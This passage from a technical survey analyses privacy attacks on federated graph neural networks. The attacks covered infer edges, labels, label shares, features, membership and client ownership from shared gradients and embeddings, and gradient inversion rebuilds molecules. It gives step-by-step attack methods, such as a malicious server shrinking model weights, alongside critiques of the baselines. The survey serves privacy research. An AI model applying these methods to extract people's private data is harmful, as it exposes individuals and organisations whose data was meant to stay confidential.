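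The result for two classes does not require a one-layer top model. Li, Sun and colleagues show that with a deeper top model, the similarity equals the cosine similarity of two vectors, multiplied by 1 if the labels match and by −1 if they differ. Each vector describes how the model's output responds to one person's representation. When they trained a model on Criteo, an online advertising dataset, the angle between these vectors was always acute, so the sign of the similarity still showed whether two labels matched.

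### More than two classes

Cora has seven classes, so the model outputs a list p of seven probabilities for each paper. Let y be a list with a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning* (Liu and Lyu, 2022) shows that the gradient is p − y multiplied by the weights of the last layer. If these weights don't distort angles much, two gradients are roughly as similar as their lists p − y.

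Before training, the model gives all C classes about the same probability. Two nodes of the same class then have a similarity of 1, and two nodes of different classes have a similarity of −1/(C − 1), which is −0.17 for Cora. It is therefore as easy to tell whether two nodes share a label as it is in the two-class example.

Later in training, the model's mistakes can make two samples with different labels as similar as two with the same label. Suppose there are three classes. Ann belongs to class 1 and Ben to class 2, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.5 for the true class and 0.5 for class 3. Their lists p − y are (−0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which have a similarity of 0.5. Carol belongs to class 1 like Ann, but the model gives her a probability of 0.5 for each of classes 1 and 2. Her list is (−0.5, 0.5, 0), and its similarity to Ann's is also 0.5.

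With several classes, the gradients depend on how the model errs as well as on the labels. Its errors depend on the features and, through the social network's representations, on the edges. The gradients could therefore, in principle, reveal something about edges that the labels don't, but only experiments can show how much.

### How accurate it is to guess from labels

To find out how much labels alone reveal, Zari and colleagues define a second attack, which declares every pair of nodes with the same label linked. Only the active party can use it directly, because it has the labels. Its accuracy follows from a few statistics of the graph:

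Acc = 2hd − d + (N/(N − 1)) (1 − Σα_c²).

N is the number of nodes, d is the density, h is the share of edges that join nodes with the same label, and α_c is the share of nodes in class c. Zari and colleagues call 1 − Σα_c² the class diversity. Multiplying this by N/(N − 1) gives the exact share of node pairs whose labels differ.

The attack predicts an edge between two nodes if their labels are equal and no edge if they differ. It is therefore correct for pairs that have different labels and no edge, and for pairs that have equal labels and an edge. Its accuracy is the share of pairs with different labels, minus the share with different labels and an edge, (1 − h)d, plus the share with equal labels and an edge, hd.

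For Cora, h is 0.81, d is 0.0014 and the class diversity is 0.82:

Acc = 2 × 0.81 × 0.0014 − 0.0014 + (2708/2707) × 0.82 = 0.0009 + 0.8203 = 0.821.

Zari and colleagues measured 81.7%. Almost all of this comes from the class diversity, because 82% of all pairs of papers are from different fields. The edges contribute less than a tenth of a percentage point. If every citation in Cora joined papers from different fields, the formula would still give 81.9%, even though the attack would find no edges.

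An adversary who always answered "no link" would be correct for 99.86% of the node pairs in Cora. The label attack finds about 4,275 of the 5,278 edges, but it flags about 659,000 pairs. About 0.65% of the flagged pairs, or one in 154, are edges. This is 4.5 times the share among all pairs, so a matching label is evidence of an edge, though weak.

The table gives the same calculation for all seven graphs that Zari and colleagues used. The last two columns follow from the statistics they report.

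| Graph | Edges joining equal labels | Class diversity | Accuracy of matching labels | Accuracy of always answering "no link" | Flagged pairs that are edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Photo | 83% | 0.84 | 83.8% | 99.6% | 2.1% |
| Cora | 81% | 0.82 | 81.7% | 99.9% | 0.65% |
| Amazon Computers | 78% | 0.79 | 79.4% | 99.7% | 1.0% |
| Citeseer | 74% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| Twitch DE | 64% | 0.48 | 48.0% | 99.7% | 0.4% |
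| Twitch EN | 60% | 0.50 | 49.7% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Twitch FR | 55% | 0.47 | 46.7% | 99.5% | 0.6% |

Matching labels is less than 50% accurate at predicting edges on the Twitch graphs because they have only two classes. Class diversity therefore can't exceed 0.5, so accuracy on a sparse graph can't be much above 50%, however strongly friends resemble each other. In Twitch DE, 64% of edges join users with the same label, compared with 52% of all pairs, so the labels still contain a little information about edges.

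Link prediction, the task of forecasting missing or future edges, has the same problem. *Attribute-Enhanced Similarity Ranking for Sparse Link Prediction* (2024) compares the task to finding a needle in a haystack, because even two nodes in the same community usually have no edge between them. *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (2015) recommends judging methods by curves that plot precision against the share of edges found.

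Having more classes does increase the risk, as the theorem implies. If all C classes are equally large, about 1/C of all pairs have matching labels, so the share of flagged pairs that are edges is about h × d × C. With Cora's density, 100 equally large classes and an h of 0.8, that share would be 11%. A label that divides people into many small groups, such as their employer, would therefore expose more friendships than a label with two values, as long as most friends still had the same label.

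### Results on seven graphs

The next table shows the percentage of pairs that each of the shop's three possible attacks classified correctly. The social network used a graph convolutional network, and the shop had half of the features. As before, Zari and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 score and reported results from the best point in training.

The last column estimates the accuracy of an adversary who knows the true labels and predicts a link whenever two labels match, assuming half of the test pairs are linked. This adversary correctly classifies a share h of the linked pairs and a share of the unlinked pairs equal to the class diversity. Its accuracy and AUC both equal the average of these two shares.

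| Graph | Gradients | Own representations | Own features | True labels (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Photo | 82.1 | 67.6 | 63.6 | 83.5 |
| Cora | 81.7 | 65.8 | 71.3 | 81.5 |
| Amazon Computers | 78.2 | 66.5 | 63.8 | 78.5 |
| Citeseer | 82.8 | 73.5 | 82.7 | 78.0 |
| Twitch DE | 58.8 | 55.4 | 56.8 | 56.0 |
| Twitch EN | 53.3 | 54.6 | 54.4 | 55.0 |
| Twitch FR | 50.9 | 50.2 | 56.0 | 51.0 |

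The gradients are the shop's best source on five of the seven graphs, though on Citeseer they are no better than the shop's own features. On Photo, Cora and Computers, they beat the better of the other two sources by at least ten percentage points. On average, they also do slightly better than the model's predictions, which only the server sees, probably because predictions contain the model's mistakes while gradients depend on the true labels.

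The estimate in the last column is a fairer comparison than the accuracies in the previous table, which are calculated over all pairs. The figures for gradients, representations and features probably come from tests with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. If those tests had covered all pairs, the threshold with the highest F1 score would have flagged only a small share of them, and the accuracies would have been close to 99%.

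On Twitch DE, the gradient attack reaches 58.8%, and the label attack would reach about 56% if it were measured on equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. Zari and colleagues use 48.0% for labels, which makes most of the difference, and conclude that the gradient attack works even where the label attack fails. On the other two Twitch graphs, the gradient attack does no better than the label attack would on equal numbers of pairs.

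Citeseer is the exception, with accuracy from gradients almost five points above the estimate for labels. Linked papers there have unusually similar features, and an adversary can reach 82.7% with the features alone. The model makes similar mistakes on papers with similar features, so their gradients are similar too. The extra accuracy could also come from the edges, since they affect the predictions as well. Deleting single edges and repeating the attack would settle this, but Zari and colleagues did not try it.

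### The same guesses on Amazon Photo

Comparing the two attacks directly gives the clearest evidence of what the gradients reveal. Zari and colleagues took 10,000 linked and 10,000 unlinked pairs of products from Amazon Photo and recorded which pairs each attack flagged.

| | Linked pairs flagged | Unlinked pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Label attack | 8,192 | 1,619 |
| Gradient attack | 8,110 | 1,630 |
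| Both attacks | 8,108 | 1,609 |

The gradient attack flagged 9,740 pairs, and all but 23 of them had matching labels. Zari and colleagues infer from this that the attack relies on label information.

The same figures show that once the labels are known, the gradient attack's output gives no further information about whether an edge exists. The sample contains 1,808 linked pairs with different labels, and the attack flagged two of them. It also flagged 21 of the 8,381 unlinked pairs with different labels, so it was no more likely to flag such a pair if an edge existed. Among pairs with matching labels, it flagged 99.0% of the linked ones and 99.4% of the unlinked ones.

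This holds for the one threshold that Zari and colleagues used. A stricter threshold might still separate linked from unlinked pairs within a category, for example if customers tend to buy together products that the model confuses in the same way. Measuring the AUC only on pairs from the same class, as Ding and colleagues proposed, would show whether it does.

The sample also makes the attack look far more precise than it would be in practice. In the sample, 83% of the flagged pairs are edges. If the attack were run on all pairs in Photo with the same error rates, about 2% of the flagged pairs would be edges.

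The experiments therefore show convincingly that training reveals labels to a party that shouldn't have them, and that this party can then guess edges better than it could from its own data, at least in graphs where linked nodes usually have the same label. They don't show that the gradients reveal any particular edge. When the social network added noise to its edges, the gradient attack's accuracy on Cora was 82.2%, compared with 81.7% without the noise, which also suggests that the attack wasn't learning about particular edges from the gradients.

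In the advertising example, the shop's results would probably be closer to those on Twitch than to those on Cora, because clicking on the same advertisement is only a weak sign that two people know each other. The advertising firm gains nothing from this attack because it already has the labels.

### When the attack works best

The gradient attack is most successful in the first epochs and becomes weaker as training continues. Zari and colleagues attribute this to the gradients shrinking towards zero as the predictions improve. Shrinkage can't be the whole reason, because cosine similarity ignores length. In the two-class example, the similarities would remain exactly 1 and −1 until the gradients became too small for the computer to represent. Li, Sun and colleagues found that on Criteo, similarity to the gradient of one known positive example separated the two classes perfectly at every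 point they checked in the first 500 steps.

The calculation for several classes suggests a further reason. At first, the model makes nearly the same prediction for everyone, so gradients differ mainly by label. Later, they also differ by the kind of mistake the model makes, which makes the groups harder to tell apart. Liu and Lyu likewise advise an adversary to collect gradients early in training, after finding that their results on two image datasets fluctuated in later epochs.

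An adversary can therefore save the first gradients it receives and ignore the rest, so shortening the training would not help.

The gradient attack's AUC hardly changed when Zari and colleagues varied the shop's share of the features from 10% to 90%. When the shop had less than half the features, this attack beat both others on every graph they plotted except Twitch FR. With larger shares, the shop could infer relations better from its own representations. A company that contributes very little to the model can therefore learn about as much from the gradients as a major partner, because the labels are the same whatever features it has.

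Other changes to the setting also had little effect:

- The AUC stayed about the same when two, three, four or five parties took part and the adversary had 20% of the features.
- Adding up to four residual blocks, which make the networks of the adversary and the server deeper, lowered the accuracy on Cora only from 81.7% to 81.3%.
- On Cora, the accuracy was 82.2% when the social network used a graph attention network, 81.7% with a graph convolutional network and 81.4% with GraphSAGE.

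Graph attention networks had the highest figure on all four graphs that Zari and colleagues tested, by between 0.5 and 2.2 points. They suggest that these networks may memorise some edges while learning how much weight to give each neighbour. But how well a model predicts would also affect its gradients slightly, and some of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of up to 1.3 points. The type of network mattered much more on the Actor graph when Wu and colleagues compared representations directly, as expected of an attack that depends on message passing.

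### An attack that follows the edges

Yang and colleagues also use labels to infer edges, but their method depends on the edge itself. They study horizontal training, for example among hospitals that each hold part of a graph of patients. A dishonest hospital wants to know whether patient u, whose record it holds, is linked to patient v.

1. The hospital records the shared model's output for v.
2. It changes the label of u in its own data, trains on the false label and uploads the result.
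3. It queries the new shared model and checks whether the output for v has changed.

If an edge joins u and v, message passing carries the disturbance from u to v, and the output for v should change noticeably. If they are far apart in the graph, the output for v should change very little. A second version of the attack keeps the label unchanged and alters the gradient for u so that the model's loss on u increases. On Citeseer, this version had 91% precision and found 92% of the links it was tested on.

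Matching labels alone don't cause a false alarm here, because the hospital compares v's output with v's own earlier output. Errors can still arise because nodes two steps away from u can also react, and because the false label changes the shared weights, which affects every patient a little. This attack works best when the model has almost finished training, whereas the gradient attack works best at the start. The main disadvantage of this attack for the adversary is that the hospital has to falsify its training data or updates, while the shop only has to keep the numbers it receives.

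## Inferring labels, attributes, membership and ownership of nodes

The gradients that the shop receives reveal which of its customers have the same label, and the shop guesses from this which of them are friends. An adversary may care more about the labels themselves, such as who clicked on an advertisement or defaulted on a loan. Other adversaries may want to know a customer's age, whether a hospital trained a model on a patient's record, or which bank a person uses.

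### Finding labels by matching gradients

BlindSage, the attack in *Label Inference Attacks against Node-level Vertical Federated GNNs*, uses only the gradients that a passive party receives anyway. The server computes these gradients from the true labels, so an adversary can search for labels that reproduce them.

1. At each training step, the shop saves the gradient for its bottom model's weights, ∇W, and the weights themselves.
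2. It builds a substitute for the server's top model and gives every customer an equal probability of belonging to each class.
3. It runs its bottom model and the substitute on its own data, computes the loss against the guessed labels, and derives a gradient ∇W′.
4. It adjusts the guessed labels and the substitute's weights to reduce the distance ‖∇W − ∇W′‖.
5. After ten adjustments, it rounds each customer's probabilities to a single class and moves on to the next training step.

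The paper tests an adversary with three levels of knowledge about the server's model. The table shows the percentage of labels that the adversary inferred correctly when all clients used graph convolutional networks. Polblogs is a graph of political blogs. Arxiv and Reddit are much larger than the other graphs.

| Graph | Knows the top model's design and the number of classes | Knows only the number of classes | Knows neither |
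|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Citeseer | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Pubmed | 100 | 98 | 96 |
| Polblogs | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| Arxiv | 37 | 36 | 35 |
| Reddit | 32 | 30 | 28 |

An adversary who doesn't know the number of classes estimates it by clustering its own representations. This works only after the bottom model has learned something, but the early gradients are the most informative. The adversary therefore saves all the gradients, counts the classes after training, and then attacks the early steps.

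The attack extracts these labels from the training rather than guessing them from correlations. If the advertising firm changed only Ann's label, the gradient for Ann would change, and so would the shop's evidence. The attack doesn't depend on homophily, so similar reasoning applies to vertical training without a graph.

The figures for the small graphs still somewhat overstate what an adversary without labels could achieve, because they come from the best of three learning rates for each graph, and such an adversary couldn't tell which rate was best.

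The shop also can't tell which class is which by matching gradients. If it swapped the names of two classes in both its guessed labels and its substitute model, it would get the same ∇W′. Unless it knows the weights of the real top model, it learns only which customers share a label. If the labels record who clicked on an advertisement, the smaller group is probably the people who clicked, since few people do. With seven groups of similar size, the shop would need to know a few customers' labels to name the groups.

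The attack's design may partly explain the much lower accuracy on Reddit. The shop receives a separate gradient for every customer, but BlindSage compares the gradients of the bottom model's weights, which add up the contributions of all nodes. With 233,000 posts, many different sets of labels could produce nearly the same total. Even so, the correct class was among the adversary's five most likely guesses for about 70% of Reddit posts. The paper suggests using the correctly inferred labels to start attacks that need some known labels.

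### Finding labels with a trained bottom model

After training, the shop still has its bottom model, and some attacks use it instead of the gradients. One attack groups people whose representations are similar. Another, model completion, adds a classifier to the bottom model and trains it on a few people whose labels the adversary knows. Both rely on the bottom model producing similar representations for people with the same label.

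*Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that bottom models mostly learn about features, and that label inference attacks succeed only when the features already form groups that match the labels. The paper tests this on five image datasets, but not on graphs. In its measurements, the top model's most informative layer had 13 to 307 times as much information about the labels as the bottom model's most informative layer.

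Liu and colleagues then kept the images and changed the labels. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one new task was to tell odd digits from even ones. The full model remained about as accurate as before, but the reported accuracy of the clustering attack fell from 85.5% to 17.0%, and that of the model completion attack fell from 93.9% to 18.7%. They conclude that the attacks' high accuracy is "largely an illusion".

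The MNIST results don't support this conclusion, because the drop comes almost entirely from the scale. Guessing is easier with fewer classes, so Liu and colleagues divide each accuracy by the chance rate of the new task and multiply it by the chance rate of the original task. With two classes instead of ten, an accuracy a becomes

a ÷ 50% × 10%.

On this scale, an adversary who got every label right would score only 20%, so 17.0% and 18.7% correspond to accuracies of 85% and 93%, practically the same as on the original task.

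SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, provides better evidence. Clustering scored 20.5% on the original task and 9.6% on the last of the three new tasks, where guessing would score 10%. On this dataset, the attack did depend on the match between features and labels.

Moving the cut layer gave clearer results because the labels stayed the same. When Liu and colleagues moved three layers from the bottom model to the top model, clustering accuracy on SVHN fell from 73.0% to 20.5%, and model completion accuracy fell from 83.9% to 64.5%. On MNIST, model completion accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 93.9%. A shallower bottom model therefore makes labels harder to infer on some datasets, but not all.

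Liu and colleagues also prove that information about the labels increases from layer to layer, but their proof treats the label as the last layer's output. A new customer's real label exists before the model runs, and no layer can add information about it that the customer's features lack. Deeper layers can still make the label easier to infer from the representation, which helps a clustering attack.

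They found that clustering gradients worked poorly even on MNIST, but they tested neither BlindSage nor a graph neural network, so their results don't refute BlindSage. An attack that infers labels from the signs of gradients at the model's output worked as well as before, but it is mostly limited to two classes and uses gradients that a passive party doesn't normally receive.

### Using labelled graphs from other fields

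Model completion requires labelled examples from the training data's own field, which a passive party may not have. *Toward More Practical Label Inference Attacks Against Graph-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) presents the Knowledge Transfer Attack, which uses labelled graphs from other fields instead. The adversary doesn't need to know the top model or the exact set of classes.

Suppose the adversary is a passive party that helps to classify the users of one social network and has a labelled graph from another. The same kind of user may have different features and numbers of friends in the two networks, so a classifier trained on one may fail on the other. The adversary therefore adds adjustable shift parameters to the graph encoder and aligns the two graphs' representations. It trains a substitute classifier on the labelled graph and uses it to infer labels in the target graph.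 Classes that occur only in the labelled graph would distort the alignment, so the adversary filters them out.

The two graphs must still share some classes. For example, a graph labelled by research field would not help an attacker infer who clicked on an advertisement. The paper reports that the attack infers private labels better than earlier attacks do.

Some of this success could come from patterns common to both graphs rather than the joint training. Running the same attack with an untrained bottom model would show how much the training contributed.

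### Estimating a client's mix of labels

In horizontal training, the server receives a combined update from each client. This makes individual labels hard to infer but can reveal how common each label is, such as the share of fraudulent accounts at a bank.

Cheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *EC-LDA*, use the weights of the model's last layer. Let K be the number of nodes the client trained on, p_kl the probability that the model gives node k for class l, and y_kl the correct answer, which is 1 if the node belongs to class l and 0 otherwise. Let I_k be the sum of the numbers that enter the last layer for node k. After one pass over the data, the total gradient for the weights that lead to output l is approximately

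ΔW_l = (1/K) Σ_k (p_kl − y_kl) I_k.

If I_k has the same value Ī for every node, the server can solve this for the number of nodes with label l:

n_l = Σ_k p_kl − K ΔW_l / Ī.

For example, suppose a bank has 1,000 accounts, 50 of them fraudulent, and the model gives every account a 50% probability of fraud. The gradient for the fraud output is then (0.5 − 0.05)Ī = 0.45Ī, and the server calculates that 1,000 × (0.5 − 0.45) = 50 accounts are fraudulent.

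In a graph neural network, I_k normally differs between nodes, and Cheng and colleagues found that it differs more with each message-passing layer. In their attack, a malicious server removes this obstacle by scaling down all the model's weights until their combined length is at most 0.01, then sending the model to the clients. Every node then gets nearly the same vector and probabilities, which the server estimates by running the model on 1,000 nodes with random features. After the attack, the server discards the clients' updates and restores the earlier model, so training loses one round.

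Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on six graphs and three types of network. The cosine similarity between the inferred and true label shares was at least 0.999 in every test. Two earlier attacks that also use gradients but leave the model unchanged reached between 0.25 and 0.68. The attack extracts label counts rather than guessing them from the graph, because the shrunken model barely distinguishes between nodes. But a client can easily detect the attack by checking the size of the weights it receives.

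Cheng and colleagues also applied the attack to link prediction, where the two labels are "edge" and "no edge". In principle, the share of each label would reveal a graph's density, which an adversary needs to choose a threshold for a link attack. The attack inferred the shares perfectly, but the clients trained on equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, so the correct share was always one half. In practice, a client usually chooses how many unlinked pairs to include, and the attack would reveal that choice rather than the density.

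*Fed-Listing* (Nakarmi, Son and colleagues, 2026) studies an honest-but-curious server that tries to infer the proportion of each label in a client's data. The server does not alter the model, but it needs a similar graph with the same set of labels as auxiliary data. It divides this graph among simulated clients whose label proportions it knows, simulates joint training, and records how each client changes the model's last layer over 50 rounds. It then trains a neural network to predict label proportions from these changes and applies it to the real clients.

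The table gives the results on Citeseer when the server used 20% of the original data for its simulations, and when it used an artificially generated graph instead. The Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the inferred and true shares, and ranges from 0 for a perfect answer to 2 for a completely wrong one.

| Labels of the client | Fed-Listing, real data | Fed-Listing, artificial graph | Random guess | EC-LDA |
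|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equally common | 0.152 | 0.451 | 0.334 | 0.000 |
| Random shares | 0.107 | 0.317 | 0.336 | 0.008 |
| One class missing | 0.412 | 0.364 | 0.625 | 0.017 |
| One class dominant | 0.928 | 1.288 | 1.467 | 0.029 |
| Only one class | 1.676 | 1.614 | 1.615 | 0.003 |

Fed-Listing usually beats random guessing, which is a weak baseline. When a client's classes are equally common, an adversary who always guessed equal shares would be exactly right without seeing any updates. The results for clients with random class shares are better evidence that the updates leak information.

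The attack fails on Citeseer clients that have only one class. A distance of 1.676 means that it gave the client's one class an average share of 16%, about what an equal split among the six classes would give. Label shares would reveal the most about these clients. If a clinic treats only one disease, for example, its label shares reveal every patient's diagnosis. The attack did better on Amazon Computers, where the distance for single-class clients was 0.860, compared with 1.732 for a random guess.

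Some adversaries want only a client's most or least common label, which researchers call its preference. In *LPIA*, Bai, Shi and colleagues (2025) infer it from the model updates a client uploads in horizontal training. For vertical training, Nakarmi and colleagues propose Surrogate Generation Preference Profiling, an attack that uses only a trained feature extractor and adapts it to data from another field. A preference can be commercially valuable, for example if it shows which product category dominates a competitor's sales, but it reveals less about any individual than a full set of labels does.

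In *PIAFGNN*, Liu, Chen and colleagues infer general properties of a client's graph other than labels. Their adversary sees only the embedding gradient that the server distributes. It uses a regression model to generate embeddings similar to the target's, then passes them to a classifier trained on shadow models. Accuracy was above 70% in most cases, but how strong that result is depends on how common the property is among graphs.

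### Reconstructing features from an embedding

Clients that hold parts of one graph may exchange embeddings of their border nodes, and an adversary can try to recover a person's features from these embeddings. *Provably Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Federated Graph Neural Networks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this on simulated transfers between 515,088 bank accounts divided among four clients. In this system, two banks both know about a transfer between their customers, but each bank keeps its own customers' features private.

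The adversary knows which client holds the target account, and some of the accounts and connections of other clients. It starts with an invented feature vector x′, computes the embedding that the account would have with these features, and adjusts x′ until the result is as close as possible to the embedding h it observed:

minimise ‖h(x′) − h‖².

Guo and colleagues found that the reconstruction became less accurate as the model included more neighbours one and two steps away.

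For example, suppose Ann has three friends and a one-layer model outputs the mean age of the four. An adversary who knows the friends' ages can multiply the mean by four and subtract those ages to get Ann's exactly. If the adversary has to guess the friends' ages, with independent errors of typically ten years each, its estimate of Ann's age will typically be off by about 10 × √3, or 17 years. With 99 friends, the error would be about 10 × √99, or nearly 100 years, making the estimate useless.

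Knowing all 99 other ages would help only if the published mean were very precise. The adversary has to multiply the mean by 100, so an error of 0.1 years in the mean becomes an error of ten years in Ann's age. In real models, an embedding may also have fewer numbers than the feature vector, and ReLU discards all negative values, so many different feature vectors can produce the same embedding.

The mean may still reveal Ann's age if her friends are all about as old as she is. The adversary then learns their age from the embedding and guesses hers by homophily. A larger neighbourhood wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the mean age of 100 classmates is just as informative as that of four.

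In every test by Guo and colleagues, the reconstruction error was larger than the average distance between an account and its nearest 1% of accounts (about 5,150). The adversary therefore couldn't recover an account's features precisely enough to tell it apart from thousands of similar ones. But this measure averages the error over all features, so the adversary could still be right about a single sensitive feature, particularly if similar accounts share it. A comparison with an adversary who has the same background knowledge but no embeddings would also be useful.

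The attack as defined uses only one embedding of each account. A client that receives embeddings of the same account in many rounds, and knows the model's weights in each round, has more equations for the same unknown features. It could therefore do better than these results suggest if it knows enough about the neighbours.

### What membership means in a graph

A photograph is either in an ordinary training set or not, but membership is less clear for a node in a graph, because the person it represents can influence the model through other people's nodes.

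Suppose Ann asks a hospital not to train on her record. The hospital removes her label but leaves her in the graph, with an edge to Ben, whose record it still uses. The network computes Ben's vector partly from Ann's features, so her features affect the prediction for Ben, the loss and the gradients for the model's weights. In a two-layer network, the same applies to everyone within two edges of a person whose label the hospital uses.

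If the graph is divided among several clients, Ann's hospital may send her vector to another hospital as a border node. She then also affects the updates of that hospital, which doesn't have her record.

Saying that Ann was in the training data can therefore mean two things. It can mean that the loss included her label, which one could test by removing the label and retraining. It can also mean that her data affected the model at all. Testing this requires deleting her node and all her edges, which also changes her neighbours' vectors. An attack may correctly find that a hospital didn't use Ann's label even though her features influenced every weight.

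*Who Owns This Sample* tests membership inference in horizontal training with a client as the adversary. The adversary trains its own graph neural network on a shadow graph, then a classifier to distinguish members from non-members by their first-layer embeddings. It applies this classifier to the shared model's embeddings of the target nodes. The table shows the AUC with five clients and federated averaging.

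| Graph | Graph convolutional network | GraphSAGE | Graph attention network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.820 | 0.658 | 0.654 |
| Citeseer | 0.860 | 0.713 | 0.640 |
| Pubmed | 0.717 | 0.624 | 0.630 |
| DBLP | 0.834 | 0.697 | 0.602 |

An AUC for membership is easier to interpret than one for edges. If the training nodes are a random sample, members and non-members don't differ systematically in their features, so guessing from features alone gives an AUC of about 0.5. Anything clearly above that must come from the training. These results are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the shadow graph that worked best. Without a shadow graph, the AUC fell below 0.60 on Cora and Pubmed.

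### Which client holds a node

The second attack in *Who Owns This Sample* is a two-stage attempt to infer which client a node belongs to, such as which bank has Ann as a customer. The adversary is again a client, but it also has to intercept the gradients that the other clients upload.

1. The adversary reconstructs an approximate graph for each client by searching for features and edges that would produce the gradients it intercepted (gradient inversion).
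2. It runs the shared model on each reconstructed graph and averages the first-layer embeddings of all nodes with the same label. This gives one typical vector, or prototype, per class and client. The adversary then computes Ann's embedding, compares it with every client's prototype for her class, and picks the client with the most similar one.

The adversary therefore has Ann's features, links and label, and wants to know only where her record is. It must also know the labels of the clients' nodes and the density of their graphs, although the paper argues that the labels are easy to infer from gradients.

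On DBLP with federated averaging, the attack identified the right client for 53.1% of nodes with three clients, 37.4% with five and 22.9% with ten. Random guessing would be right 33.3%, 20% and 10% of the time. Accuracy falls with more clients, partly because the reconstructed graphs get worse. With three clients, accuracy ranged from 36.2% to 72.3% depending on how the server combined the updates.

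Random choice is too weak a baseline. The researchers divided each graph with METIS, an algorithm that tries to cut as few edges as possible, so nodes of the same class tend to end up with the same client. Suppose one of three banks has 60% of all business customers. An adversary who guesses this bank for every business customer will be right 60% of the time, without comparing any embeddings. The attack assumes that the adversary knows the clients' labels, so the adversary could make this guess.

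The attack also rules out every client that has no nodes of Ann's class, which could explain some of its success. Comparing the attack with a guess based only on label counts would show how much the reconstructed features add. In one of the paper's tests with ten clients, using prototypes raised accuracy from 20.8% to 28.0%, so the way the adversary compares embeddings affects the result.

### Which attacks need auxiliary data

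The table compares what each adversary needs besides the messages it receives or intercepts.

| Target | Attack | Adversary | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | BlindSage | Passive party | Nothing to group people, but some knowledge to name the groups |
| Labels | Model completion | Passive party | A few labelled examples |
| Labels | Knowledge Transfer Attack | Passive party | Labelled graphs from other fields with some of the same classes |
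| Label shares | EC-LDA | Malicious server | Nothing |
| Label shares | Fed-Listing | Honest-but-curious server | A similar graph with the same set of labels |
| Features | Embedding matching | Client or other recipient of embeddings | The client that holds the node, and some of the other nodes and edges |
| Membership | Shadow-graph classifier | Client | A public graph of the same kind |
| Ownership | Prototype matching | Client that intercepts gradients | The node's features, links and label, the clients' labels and the density of their graphs |

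An adversary needs the least auxiliary data to infer labels because the gradient at the model's output is the difference between the prediction and the true label. The adversary sees a node's features only after the model has mixed them with those of other nodes, so it needs to know something about these nodes to separate the features.

An adversary can also make up for missing data by interfering with training. Both EC-LDA and Fed-Listing infer the proportion of nodes with each label, but the server in EC-LDA doesn't need a similar graph because it alters the model. A bank therefore can't assume that its proportion of fraudulent accounts will stay private just because nobody else has comparable data.

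## Rebuilding whole graphs from shared gradients and embeddings

In horizontal training, an adversary may try to reconstruct a client's entire graph. Suppose several laboratories jointly train a model to predict whether a molecule is toxic. Each molecule is a graph, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Unpublished molecules may be a laboratory's most valuable secret. The laboratories exchange only gradients, but an adversary who sees a gradient can search for a molecule that would have produced it.

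### Matching gradients

Researchers call this search gradient inversion. Zhu and colleagues developed it in 2019 for images and text, and *Gradient Inversion Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Sinha, Du and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to graphs. The attack matches gradients as BlindSage does, but here a curious server guesses a whole molecule instead of labels. The server starts with random features X̂ and a random adjacency matrix Â, runs the shared model on them, and adjusts both to reduce the distance ‖∇Ŵ − ∇W‖² between the resulting gradient ∇Ŵ and the gradient ∇W that the laboratory uploaded.

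Sinha and colleagues measure the distance by cosine similarity instead. They assume that the server knows the label, because the gradients usually reveal it.

This method suits images because the server can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the match improves. A bond either exists or doesn't, so the server lets the entries of Â take any value during the search and rounds them at the end, which can ruin a good match. Suppose a layer adds up the features of an atom's neighbours, and the atom is bonded to one of two identical carbon atoms. A full bond with either carbon gives the same sum as half a bond with each. If the search stops at two halves, rounding produces either two bonds or none, instead of one.

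*FedGIG* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the original method on molecules. On MUTAG, a collection of compounds labelled by whether they cause mutations, the method recovered no entry of the adjacency matrix exactly. After rounding, 65% of the entries were correct, but the AUC was 0.499, no better than guessing.

### Assumptions about what graphs look like

Both papers improve the search by telling it what kind of graph to expect. Sinha and colleagues call their attack Graph Leakage from Gradients. It adds a penalty for large entries in Â, since most real graphs have few edges, and a second penalty for edges between nodes with different features:

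Σ ‖x_i/√d_i − x_j/√d_j‖², summed over all edges (i, j).

Here x_i is the feature vector of node i and d_i is its number of neighbours. If two graphs fit the gradient equally well, the second penalty makes the server choose the one whose linked nodes are more alike. This assumption of homophily suits social networks better than molecules, where bonds often join different elements.

Sinha and colleagues describe seven versions of the adversary. Some know the features and try to recover the edges, while others know the edges and try to recover the features. The most ambitious try to recover both from only the gradients and the labels. For node classification, the versions that recover edges also receive a separate gradient for every node in a neighbourhood. This assumption favours the adversary, because a client normally uploads one gradient that combines all its nodes.

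Sinha and colleagues contrast their attack with GRAIN (Drencheva et al., 2025), which avoids rounding by assembling the graph from small candidate pieces and discarding those that don't fit the gradient. They object that GRAIN relies on features that include each node's number of neighbours, which an attacker may not have.

Xiao and colleagues force Â to look like a molecule during the search, instead of only rounding it afterwards:

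1. They remove bonds between an atom and itself, and make Â symmetric, so that a bond from atom 1 to atom 2 is also a bond from 2 to 1.
2. For each atom, they keep only the strongest candidate bonds. The number they keep falls as the search continues, to a final limit of four or five.
3. They round each remaining entry to 0 or 1, and penalise the total number of bonds.
4. They pass the result through an autoencoder, a network that has learned from other molecules to fill in missing bonds, for example to complete a ring.

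This raised the AUC to between 0.655 and 0.755 on five collections of molecules. On one of them, NCI1, 93.6% of the entries were correct, but an adversary who predicted no bonds at all would get about 93% right. *Rethinking Generative Reconstruction Attacks against Graph Neural Network Models* (Keji and Dibbo, 2026) lists an average of about 30 atoms and 32 bonds for the compounds in NCI1. A compound of this size has 435 pairs of atoms, so only about 7% of the pairs are bonded.

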